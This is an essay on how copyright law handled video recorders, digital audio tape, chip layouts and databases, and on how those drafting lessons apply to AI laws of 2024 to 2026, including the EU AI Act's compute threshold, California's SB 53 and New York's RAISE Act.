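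## Video recorders, chip designs and databases: three questions settled in different ways

CONTU proposed no new rule on three other subjects, each for a different reason. It declined to study home videotaping because Congress, in asking about machine reproduction, had meant photocopying. It added that taping raised policy questions "not related to technology per se", which is an odd reason because the commission was set up to study new technological uses. It also knew that a lawsuit over video recorders was already under way. A manufacturer asked it to consider microchip layouts, but the request came too late for proper study. CONTU thought databases needed no new law because copyright already covered them as compilations.

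The Supreme Court settled the question of video recorders, Congress wrote a separate statute for chip designs, and the United States and Europe reached different answers on databases. In 1992 Congress also wrote a statute for digital audio tape, which consumers could not yet buy when CONTU reported.

### The Betamax

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They wanted damages and an order that Sony either stop selling the machine or make it unable to record copyrighted broadcasts. They asked for nothing from the people who taped programmes at home, so they had to show that those people were infringing and that Sony was responsible. The 1976 Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement.

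The trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 1981 and suggested a continuing royalty as a possible alternative to a ban. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five votes to four, in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

Writing for the majority, Justice Stevens took his test from patent law, which lets people sell an ordinary article even if some buyers will use it to infringe. He held that a company may sell copying equipment if it is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax passed because most owners used it for time-shifting, or recording a programme to watch once later and then erase.

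Stevens gave two reasons why time-shifting was lawful. The first was that many copyright owners didn't mind it. Universal and Disney together supplied well under 10 per cent of television programming, and the major sports leagues, religious broadcasters and Fred Rogers, whose children's programme was watched by three million families each day, had testified that home taping was fine with them. The second was that time-shifting was fair use even when the owner objected, because viewers made no profit from it and the studios had already invited them to watch for free. Because the use was noncommercial, Stevens required the owner to prove "some meaningful likelihood of future harm".

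The studios admitted that they had suffered no harm so far, so everything depended on their forecasts, and the trial judge had rejected them all:

| The studios' forecast | The trial judge's answer |
|---|---|
| Ratings would miss people who taped a programme | The ratings company Nielsen could already detect a Betamax recording |
| People would watch tapes instead of live television or films at the cinema | They might equally play tapes when nothing else appealed to them |
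| Reruns would attract fewer viewers | A bigger first audience usually raised the price of reruns |
| Viewers would skip the advertisements | Skipping was tedious, and only a quarter of owners fast-forwarded through them |

The last answer assumed that recorders would stay as clumsy as they were in 1979. The others were reasonable, but they were guesses too.

Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought Sony should have borne the risk of a wrong guess about harm. Proof of probable harm "may be impossible" while a technology is new, so he would have required the studios to show only a reasonable possibility of harm, at least where copying gave the public nothing new. He also pointed out that many owners were building home libraries of tapes, which Stevens said very little about. The average owner had between 25 and 32 tapes, and over 40 per cent of those in Sony's survey planned to watch their tapes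 more than once.

Blackmun also thought the studios had lost a market, since people willing to buy a recorder would probably pay a royalty too. This reasoning is circular in the same way as the later ruling against Texaco.

Stevens probably had the better rule for dealing with risk. If taping had ruined television, the damage would have shown up in the studios' accounts, and Congress could have added a royalty. If the Court had let studios block the recorder, nobody could have measured what the public had lost. But Blackmun correctly predicted that the ruling would give Congress little reason to act. According to the Congressional Research Service (1985), nobody was then trying to forbid home taping, and the argument was about payment. Congress never enacted a general exemption for home video taping or a charge on video recorders.

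### The Boston strangler

In April 1982, while the case was still pending, Jack Valenti of the Motion Picture Association of America told a House subcommittee that the video recorder was to film producers and the public "as the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone" (Schoen, *Valenti's "Boston Strangler" Testimony*). He was supporting a charge on recorders and blank tapes, with the proceeds going to the film and television industry (Conversable Economist, *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television*, 2014).

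Americans bought about four million video recorders in 1983 and nearly twice as many in 1984, according to EBSCO. The Entertainment Merchants Association's chronology *1980* puts sales at 11 million in 1985, when almost 30 per cent of homes with a television had a recorder. A couple of years earlier, forecasters had expected ownership to reach roughly that level by 1990. In 1986 Americans spent $4.38 billion renting and buying videos, more than they spent at the cinema. Before the end of the decade, home video had replaced cinemas as the largest source of film revenue, according to *The Brave New Ancillary World*.

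The studios had thought of the recorder mainly as a machine for copying broadcasts, but it also played tapes that they could sell. The money came from these prerecorded tapes, so it is weaker evidence about home taping than people often assume. *The Brave New Ancillary World* also reports that network television fell from nearly 11 per cent of film revenue to less than 1 per cent over the same decade. Home taping could have contributed, but a simpler explanation is that most people who wanted to see a film had already rented it.

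The figures are a good argument against the ban the studios originally wanted, which might have kept recorders out of millions of homes. They are a much weaker argument against Valenti's charge, because adding a few dollars to the price of a machine that cost several hundred would probably not have stopped many people from buying one.

### From Grokster to Cox

Stevens's test depends on what a product can do, so a company could build its business on infringement and point to a few lawful uses. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that people used mostly to share copyrighted music and films, and made their money from advertising. An appeals court thought the Betamax ruling protected them.

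In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a company that actively encourages infringement is liable for it, even if its product also has lawful uses. Both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that courts had shut down, and neither had tried to filter out infringing files. The Court left the Betamax test as it was, but twenty-one years after the test appeared, the justices still could not agree on what "substantial" meant. In separate opinions, three justices thought lawful files, perhaps a tenth of the total, were enough to pass the test, and three others thought the evidence of lawful use was too thin.

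In the next case, record companies sued Cox, an internet service provider with about six million subscribers, for continuing to connect customers it knew were sharing music illegally. They had sent Cox 163,148 notices in roughly two years. They pointed out that in that time Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified to it. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

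In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule from the case over Sony's video recorder and threw out a verdict for Sony's music business. Justice Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough.

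Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because the record companies could not prove that Cox meant to help anyone infringe. But she thought neither earlier case had limited copyright owners to those two kinds of proof. Under Thomas's rule, she wrote, a provider could safely connect a customer who said the other company in town had cut him off after years of piracy.

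Sotomayor has the stronger reading of the precedents. Stevens had stressed that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale, and he contrasted this with cases involving a continuing relationship. Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and could disconnect them. The Court's result is easier to defend than its reasoning, because an internet address usually serves a whole household, café or dormitory, and disconnecting it punishes everyone there.

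The ruling also weakened a 1998 statute in which Congress protected internet providers from this kind of liability if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Cox's own lawyer conceded at the hearing that the protection would no longer have any effect if Cox won. Thomas answered that the statute only creates defences and does not make anyone liable. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the Court seemingly rejected a standard that appeals courts had used for over fifty years. Donaldson (2026), in *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*, reports that Perlmutter told senators in May that the decision had left "a bit of a hole in the law". Perlmutter suggested that Congress could write the older doctrine into the statute, deal with online providers directly, or allow injunctions against providers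 who were not at fault.

The Betamax test has lasted 42 years without an amendment, and its wording isn't specific to tape. But because judges made the rule, they could also change its scope, and Congress had written part of the 1998 statute on the assumption that they wouldn't.

### A law for digital tape

Digital audio tape, which reached the market in the late 1980s, could copy a compact disc, and then copy that copy, with no loss of quality. Record companies and songwriters threatened to sue manufacturers, and songwriters sued Sony in 1990. The music and electronics industries reached an agreement the next year and took a bill to Congress. William Hughes, who was then also trying to abolish the library photocopying review, chaired the hearing printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992).

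The resulting Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 works as follows:

- The manufacturer or importer of a digital audio recorder pays a royalty of 2 per cent of its wholesale price, normally at least $1 and at most $8. The royalty on blank digital tapes and discs is 3 per cent.
- Each recorder must contain a system that lets the owner copy an original disc but not make further copies from the copy.
- In return, copyright owners cannot sue consumers for using such a recorder, or an ordinary tape recorder, to copy music for noncommercial purposes.

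On a recorder with a wholesale price of $300, the royalty is $6. Two-thirds goes to record companies and performers, and one-third to songwriters and music publishers. Congress at least avoided the mistake of the piano-roll royalty, because a percentage rises with prices, although the $8 ceiling does not.

The Act's weakness was its definitions. It covers a recorder only if the machine's main purpose is to make private copies of music. It also defines a digital musical recording as an object that contains sounds and little else, and excludes any that contain computer programs. Computer companies did not want to pay a music royalty on general-purpose machines, and these definitions kept computers out of the scheme.

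In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a pocket MP3 player that held about an hour of music. Owners copied compact discs onto a computer, then moved the files to the player. The record industry sued for royalties and copy controls. In 1999 the appeals court for the western states held that the Act did not cover the Rio because it copied from a hard disk, which also contains programs and so is not a digital musical recording. The computer was exempt because recording music was not its main purpose, and this put players that copied from it outside the Act too. In 2020 another appeals court used the same definitions to exempt car stereos that copied discs onto a hard drive.

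Few consumers ever bought digital tape recorders, so the Act regulated a minor product and did not cover the one that replaced it. A wider definition would have created a different problem by making people who used computers for spreadsheets pay record companies. Congress could have avoided both problems with a review clause, but the parties had negotiated a settlement of their own dispute and had little reason to reopen it.

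### A separate right for chips

A microchip has several layers of circuitry. In the 1970s manufacturers made each layer with a mask, a kind of photographic stencil. In a statement printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Protection for Semiconductor Chips* (1984), Senator Charles Mathias described how pirates copied chips. They bought a device, took out the chip, scraped off its plastic coating, photographed the circuits and made their own masks from enlargements. Copying cost a small fraction of what the original designer had spent.

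At a 1979 hearing in San Jose, the chip industry was divided over whether it wanted protection. By 1983 the bill's sponsor, Don Edwards, reported unanimous support. His new version would have protected chip layouts under copyright, but for only ten years. It would also have let competitors study a chip to design their own and protected buyers who did not know a chip was pirated.

In 1984 the Senate passed a bill to protect chip designs by copyright. The House preferred a sui generis right, outside both copyright and patents. Copyright had never covered the useful features of a machine, and a chip's layout is entirely useful, so House members feared that protecting it would weaken the rule for everything else. A copyright for chips would also have needed exceptions to the normal term and remedies, and copyright treaties might have obliged the United States to protect foreign chips without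 getting anything in return. These reasons resemble Hersey's objections to copyright in object code. Congress had set aside his objections in 1980, but this time the House's view prevailed.

The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects chip layouts for ten years, but owners lose that protection if they don't register within two years of first selling the chip. A competitor may copy a layout to study it, then use what it learns in its own original layout. Foreign companies could get protection if their governments were moving towards protecting American chips, and Japan and the European Community soon passed similar laws.

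Hardly anyone has sued under the Act. In the best-known case, AMD had spent two and a half years and about $3 million developing chips to compete with Brooktree's, and had kept detailed records to prove that the work was its own. A jury still found that AMD had copied the design of a memory cell repeated across most of the chip, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1992. Another appeals court ruled for the chip designer Altera in 2005, but very few other cases reached an appeals court.

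One explanation is that the Act worked. It made plain photographic copying clearly illegal, so respectable companies stopped, and AMD's records suggest engineers took the law seriously. The other explanation is that copying became impractical. Mathias said engineers were doubling the number of components on a chip every year. As chips gained more and smaller parts, they took longer to trace, and anyone copying them also had to match the original factory's manufacturing process. By the time the copy was ready, customers might want the next model.

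The lack of lawsuits fits both explanations. The Act may well have mattered in its first few years, when photographing a chip was still practical, but advances in manufacturing are probably the main reason there have been so few lawsuits since then. Either way, the statute was a low-risk precaution, because it gave owners little power over anyone who was not copying layouts.

### The telephone book

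CONTU had compared a database to a telephone directory. Copyright would protect the "systematized form" of the data but not any single number or address. CONTU relied on court decisions about directories in assuming that anyone who copied a substantial part would probably infringe.

Many of those decisions rested on a doctrine called "sweat of the brow", under which hard work in collecting facts could earn a copyright. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), which later helped Judge Walker in the Altai case. Feist published a directory covering eleven telephone areas in Kansas. Rural, a local telephone company, refused to license its listings, but Feist took them anyway. Of Feist's 46,878 listings, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copyists.

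Rural lost. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor held that copyright protects a collection of facts only if its author selected or arranged them with at least a little creativity, and that listing everyone in town alphabetically involves none. She based this partly on the Constitution, so Congress could not restore the old doctrine just by amending copyright law. A CONTU footnote had quoted the 1976 Act's requirement that a compilation be "an original work of authorship", but the commission did not consider what would happen if judges took it literally.

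### Two answers for databases

The European Union created a separate right for databases in 1996. It refused this right to American producers unless the United States offered something comparable, much as Congress had done with chips. This worried American database companies. The House Judiciary Committee's *Collections of Information Antipiracy Act* (1999) warned of "an enormous competitive disadvantage" in Europe and predicted that piracy would be rampant without a new law. The committee's bill was narrower than the European right:

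| | European right, 1996 | House bill, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| What earns protection | substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents | substantial investment in gathering, organizing or maintaining the information |
| What the owner must show | someone took or reused a substantial part | the same, and material harm to the owner's market |
| Term | 15 years, and a new term after substantial new investment | 15 years for each portion |
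| Main exceptions | a short list that member countries could choose to adopt | reasonable uses such as teaching, research and comment, plus most news reporting |

The House had passed similar provisions twice in 1998, once as part of the bill that also protected internet providers, but the Senate did not agree to them. Neither the 1999 bill nor a last attempt in 2003 became law. Scientists, universities and libraries opposed the bills because research depends on reusing other people's data, and some internet companies had the same concern about their business.

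Databases offered a good comparison between countries with different rules, which software had not. In its first evaluation, in 2005, the European Commission counted European entries in an industry directory and found 3,092 for 1998, 4,085 for 2001 and 3,095 for 2004. European production had therefore returned to about its 1998 level. North America had no database right, but its share of the directory was rising. The Commission concluded that the right had no proven effect on database production. But publishers told it they needed the protection, and it left the law unchanged.

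Fisher, Chicot and colleagues (2018), in *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC*, came to much the same conclusion for the Commission thirteen years later. They called the right's effect on investment "unproven and still highly contested". Database makers valued the right, but their survey answers suggested it had not encouraged them to invest. Most people consulted reported small benefits and costs, and many database users had barely heard of the right. The study advised the Commission to consider abolishing it.

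This evidence does not prove that the right failed. A tiny database and a huge one each count as one entry in a directory, and American companies also had contracts, passwords and a larger home market. But after more than twenty years, the right's supporters had not shown that it increased investment. The committee's warning about American companies also looks badly wrong, since they remained the largest producers.

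The European Court of Justice limited the damage the right could do when it held in 2004 that money spent on creating data does not count towards the investment that earns protection. A football league therefore cannot use the expense of deciding when its teams will play to claim a right in the fixture list. Otherwise the league could have controlled facts that nobody else could collect. In a 2015 case involving the airline Ryanair, the court held that the directive's safeguards for users do not apply to a database that has neither copyright nor the special right. Oddly, this means the owner of such a database may be freer to restrict customers by contract than the owner of a protected one.

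Chips and databases both got their own statutes. The chip industry could show Congress how pirates worked, whereas the case for the database right rested mainly on a forecast that producers would invest too little without it. The chip right also covers a narrow kind of copying and ends after ten years, while the owner of a database that needs constant updating may be able to renew protection indefinitely. Fisher and colleagues suggested five-year terms, renewable only if the owner registered and deposited a copy.

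The European Union has kept the right and its fifteen-year term. In 2023 it passed the Data Act, which prevents companies from using the right to withhold data that connected products, such as cars and household appliances, generate in use.

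## The same drafting choices in AI laws of 2024 to 2026

The European database right survived partly because publishers had come to rely on it before anyone checked whether it worked. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

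Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily, because he did not think better forecasts would solve the dilemma. The people who wrote AI laws between 2024 and 2026 faced the same dilemma, so we should ask of each law who would notice that a rule had gone wrong and who could then change it.

### Does neutral wording last longer?

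Technology-neutral wording seems to avoid the dilemma, because a law that names an effect should still apply when the machines change. It also stops companies from escaping a rule by switching devices, as makers of MP3 players did with the Audio Home Recording Act.

Some legal scholars disagree. Brad Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) uses copyright to argue that technology-neutral wording only hides lawmakers' guess about future technology. When Congress covered devices "later developed", it applied its 1976 policy to machines whose effects it had not seen, and left judges to decide whether each new use was like the old ones.

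Paul Ohm had gone further in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), arguing that laws on police surveillance should name particular technologies. He reasoned that the police would then have to ask for new powers when the technology changed, and lawmakers could debate the new device with some facts about it. On this view, an outdated rule prompts lawmakers to review the law, as a review clause would. But this works only if the people hurt by the gap in the law can get the legislature's attention. Even though record companies had plenty of lobbyists, Congress did not give sound recordings a federal copyright until 1971.

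Most of the new AI laws combine the two approaches. They describe the harm in general words and use a number to decide which companies must address it.

### Ten to the twenty-fifth

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and run chatbots. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as testing for serious dangers and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 51* currently puts a model in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also add a model to the group if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

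This combination is sensible because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, and the general words can cover a dangerous model that falls below it.

The threshold will become outdated, though, because it will miss some capable models and catch some ordinary ones. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^25 operations to reach a certain skill at writing malicious software, and better training methods cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. A year later, a competitor could build an equally skilled model with about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. LexisNexis warned in *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) that the threshold was being undermined by efficiency gains and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs.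 The law firm Pinsent Masons raised a similar question about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for training strong models cheaply.

The drafters expected this. The Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes with power lent by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. Either body can block the rule within three months. The power lasts five years and then renews automatically unless one of them objects. This process is much quicker than amending a statute. The Commission's power resembles that of the royalty commission under the 1976 Act, which could change the piano-roll rate on its own.

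The weak point is the phrase "when necessary", which sets no deadline for the Commission to decide. The official text of July 2026 still had 10^25.

### A new ban and a later deadline

*Article 112* of the Act also requires the European Commission to check the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses once a year. From August 2028, the Commission must also report every four years on broader questions, such as whether to add whole new areas to the high-risk list. It must evaluate the entire Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

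The European Commission's first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. Officials had sorted 3,791 incidents from an international database, but the incidents ended in May 2025, a year before the report appeared. They found most changes premature because the rules on high-risk uses did not yet apply and enforcement of the prohibitions had not begun, so there was little experience to review. They put therapy chatbots and AI companions on a list for monitoring.

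The review did find one gap in the list of prohibited uses, which did not cover AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Parliament and the Council closed the gap seven weeks later in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The review, which only produced a report, probably did little to cause this quick action, because the institutions were already negotiating the regulation and "nudification" apps had become widespread.

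The wording of the European ban is worth comparing with the long American argument over video recorders. The ban covers companies that sell a system intended to make such images, and companies whose system could foreseeably and repeatedly produce them if they have not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. In *Cox*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court held that failing to stop known infringement was not enough for liability. The regulation's explanatory text measures adequacy against state-of-the-art safeguards, so companies will have to do more as filters improve, even if the law is not amended.

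The same regulation postponed the rules on high-risk AI:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, as were some of the national authorities that were supposed to supervise those companies. In 1976, Congress froze the law on computer uses before writing any new rules. The European Union wrote its rules before everything needed to apply them was ready, so companies can at least read what they will have to do.

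The sixteen-month delay also exempts more systems, because a system already on the market when the rules begin does not have to comply until its maker significantly changes the design. For example, a company that first sells a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 can still sell the same version to private employers in 2030 without meeting the requirements, while a competitor that starts in January 2028 has to meet them all. Most software changes often, which should limit the problem, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to argue that each change was minor. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

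### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted its law on advanced AI, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law covers "frontier developers", which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes as those that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. According to the National Law Review, the legislature had in mind a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

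That description of harm is technology-neutral and may last for decades. The revenue test is less likely to last. Suppose a new laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model above the threshold and sells nothing for a year. Its model could be as dangerous as anyone's, but the laboratory would have few duties because it has no revenue. The legislature knew it was leaving some developers out. It found that smaller companies' models might one day require "additional legislation", according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

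By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend "whether and how to update" SB 53's definitions, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but it can't change them itself. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts let the Attorney General change them by rule. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given that power to an expert body from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis. Either method would have been faster than the one California adopted.

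The choice is defensible because the definitions decide which companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and elected legislators should probably make that decision. But the department is now in much the same position as the Register was with library photocopying, although it reports every year instead of every five years, which gives the legislature more chances to act.

New York's RAISE Act originally used different definitions, applying to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).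 In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. They replaced the computing test for large developers with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A shared definition is easier for companies, but it leaves the same gap in both states' laws. If California updates its definitions, New York will presumably have to update its own separately.

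New York, however, gave its officials more power. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the Act. The law firm Davis Polk adds that the office may accept federal requirements as an alternative standard for incident reports. If Congress later passes a reporting law, a company might have to file only one report, and New York would not need to amend its statute.

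Illinois went further on evidence. Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. According to the California Assembly, a mid-2025 draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, but only from 2030, so that an auditing industry could develop first.

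In the photocopying disputes, the party that could collect the evidence had no reason to. Audits might fix this problem for AI. But if an auditor can check only whether a company followed its own plan, a company with a weak plan will pass as long as it does what the plan says.

### Old powers for new models

Without a comparable federal law, US agencies have used powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what Americans may send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

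The Federal Trade Commission has relied on its 1938 power over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law.

These old statutes are good evidence in favor of general wording. Nobody drafting a consumer law in 1938 was thinking about language models, yet the agency could apply it to them without waiting for Congress. But each power still has the purpose Congress gave it. Consumer law works well against a company that exaggerates how safe its product is, but is less suited to one that describes a dangerous model honestly. The word "unfair" might cover the second case.

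Officials using a borrowed power may also explain their decisions less. When Judge Walker rejected the *Whelan* test for software in 1992, judges elsewhere could read both opinions and choose the better one. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), outsiders cannot yet compare the government's reasons for its decisions on AI models in that way.

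### Exemptions that last three years

If everyone ignores California's yearly recommendations or the European reviews, the rules stay as they are. The same was true of the library photocopying review that Congress repealed in 1992. Congress used a different kind of review in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998.

Section 1201 of that Act bans people from breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. The ban can apply even when the person has a lawful reason, such as repairing a tractor whose software is locked. Congress worried about this and created a process for temporary exemptions:

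1. People who want an exemption petition the Copyright Office. They have to show that the ban is interfering with a lawful use, or probably will within three years.
2. Opponents reply, and the Register consults the Commerce Department and makes a recommendation.
3. The Librarian of Congress decides which exemptions to grant.
4. Each exemption ends after three years unless the Librarian grants it again.

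Since 2018 the Copyright Office has accepted short renewal petitions when nobody seriously disputes that the need continues. Before that, supporters had to prove the whole case again each time.

An expiry date can prompt Congress to act, as it did with mobile phones. From 2006 the Librarian of Congress let owners unlock their phones to use them on another company's network, but in 2012 he did not extend the exemption to newly bought phones. More than 114,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and in 2014 Congress restored the exemption. A report recommending the exemption would probably have attracted far less attention than its expiry did.

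The process is hard on people with less popular causes. Blind readers who need to unlock e-books have had to request an exemption again every three years, though the ban never expires. The Librarian also cannot exempt the sale of unlocking tools, so a farmer may be allowed to break a lock even though nobody can legally sell her a tool to do it.

Perlmutter, the current Register, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that Congress should make some repeatedly granted exemptions permanent. She listed those for assistive reading technology and for the diagnosis, maintenance and repair of certain devices, and also wanted broader permanent exemptions for security and encryption research. ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026) reports that she thought the time was right, and gave farm machinery as an example. The Office had first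 recommended this in 2017. The process has been good at collecting evidence about which exemptions people need, but Congress has taken at least nine years to use it.

In the 2024 round of the exemption process, researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI models for bias and other faults. The Register recommended against it, mainly because the obstacles the researchers described, such as companies closing their accounts, did not come from the ban on breaking locks.

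The various reviews differ most in what happens if nobody does anything:

| Provision | Who decides, and when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU computing threshold | the Commission, when necessary | the number stays |
| EU lists of prohibited and high-risk uses | the Commission reports yearly | the lists stay |
| Commission's power to change the threshold | Parliament and the Council, every five years | the power continues |
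| California's definitions | a department advises yearly, and the legislature decides | the definitions stay |
| Exemptions from the ban on breaking locks | the Librarian, every three years | the exemption ends |

An expiry date puts pressure on whoever would lose from the expiry, so a drafter has to choose that party carefully. If California's whole law lapsed every three years, large developers could escape their duties by delaying the renewal vote. If a developer's exemption from some safety duty lapsed instead, the developer would have to return with evidence that the exemption was still safe, which large developers can afford much more easily than blind readers can.

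### A second CONTU?

Judge Walker suggested "a CONTU II" in 1992. Thirty years later, Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons asked the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office to set up a national commission on AI (U.S. Senate, 2022). Its members would come from government, universities, industry and public advocacy groups, and it would consider new kinds of protection, including sui generis rights, for works and inventions made with AI. The senators wanted it running by October 2023 and finished by the end of 2024.

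The two offices replied that December and, according to Perlmutter's testimony, promised outreach and a public inquiry in 2023. The Copyright Office then received more than 10,000 comments and produced its three-part report. It quickly did much of the evidence-gathering that a commission would do. But an agency normally publishes a single view, while CONTU also published Hersey's dissent, which identified several weaknesses in the majority's argument before any court encountered them.

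In June 2023 Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo proposed a broader commission on AI regulation, with twenty members divided equally between the parties. Their bill did not become law. *Copyright in Congress*, a review of 2025 by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, describes bills on subjects including AI training records and pirate websites, but none that would create a commission.

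Organized groups have opposed new copyright legislation more than they have opposed a commission. CCIA (2023), the technology trade association, told senators that existing copyright law already covers AI. That September, a coalition warned Congress in a letter that new copyright laws could jeopardize AI's benefits (Foundation for American Innovation, *Generative AI and Copyright*, 2023). Library groups also think the Copyright Act can handle AI without amendment, and ARL reports that Perlmutter called amending the fair use section "potentially premature". People who think the present law is adequate have little reason to want a commission whose job is to suggest changes.

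Copyright scholars seem more willing to revise the statute. Mak (2026) reports in *The Copyright Act in the age of AI* that several scholars proposed updates at a Stanford meeting on the statute's fiftieth anniversary, while others warned against stretching the old law too far.

The best objection to a commission is that it takes too long. CONTU's software amendment became law six years after Congress created the commission. But California has shown that a small expert group can work much faster. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, the governor convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53, which a California Assembly analysis traces to this work, became law exactly a year after the veto. The group had a narrower job than CONTU, though, and the legislature already had a bill waiting.

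### Where the comparison with copyright is weak

Copyright disputes were mostly about money. If the Court of Claims was wrong to allow library photocopying in 1973, the publisher Williams & Wilkins lost some royalties, which Congress could have made up later. A mistake in an AI law could lead to harm that can't be reversed, such as an incident that kills fifty people.

Many mistakes in the areas AI laws regulate can be repaired, as they can in copyright. A company whose faulty program wrongly rejects a job applicant can pay compensation, and legislators can correct a badly drafted rule on hiring software after a few years. Copyright is a reasonable guide to such rules, but a poor guide to the provisions on catastrophes that make up most of SB 53.

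The objection is strongest against waiting for proof of harm. Justice Stevens could safely ask the film studios for evidence because Congress could have corrected a mistake about home taping later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one option is irreversible and more information is coming, there is an extra reason to choose the reversible one. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, and nobody is sure whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can publish next year if tests find no danger, but it cannot take the weights back once thousands of people have downloaded them.

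Delay can also do permanent harm. If the same model would speed up the search for a treatment, some patients may die during the extra year. Arrow and Fisher's argument is a reason for more caution, but someone still has to estimate both risks. Jack Valenti wrongly predicted that the video recorder would ruin the film industry, so lawmakers should not accept every warning of disaster. They could reasonably ask for a plausible account of how the disaster would happen and for tests of whether a model can do what that account assumes, without waiting for the harm to occur.

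AI also changes much faster. Congress had sixteen years between the first Xerox 914 and the 1976 Act. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before finishing. At that speed, the six years that judges took to replace the *Whelan* test would cover several generations of models, which is a good reason to expect less help from courts than software companies eventually got. The drafting problems still matter, because a fixed number or a slow review fails sooner when the technology changes faster.

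Copyright and AI laws also differ in who enforces them. Copyright owners usually know what they own, and they sue when they find someone copying it. Those lawsuits let courts correct their early mistakes about software. People whom a dangerous model might injure do not know who they are until they are hurt, so they cannot bring a series of small cases beforehand to test the rules. Incident reports and the Illinois audits could supply some of the missing information, but regulators will have to look for the kinds of problems that, in copyright, owners would take to court.
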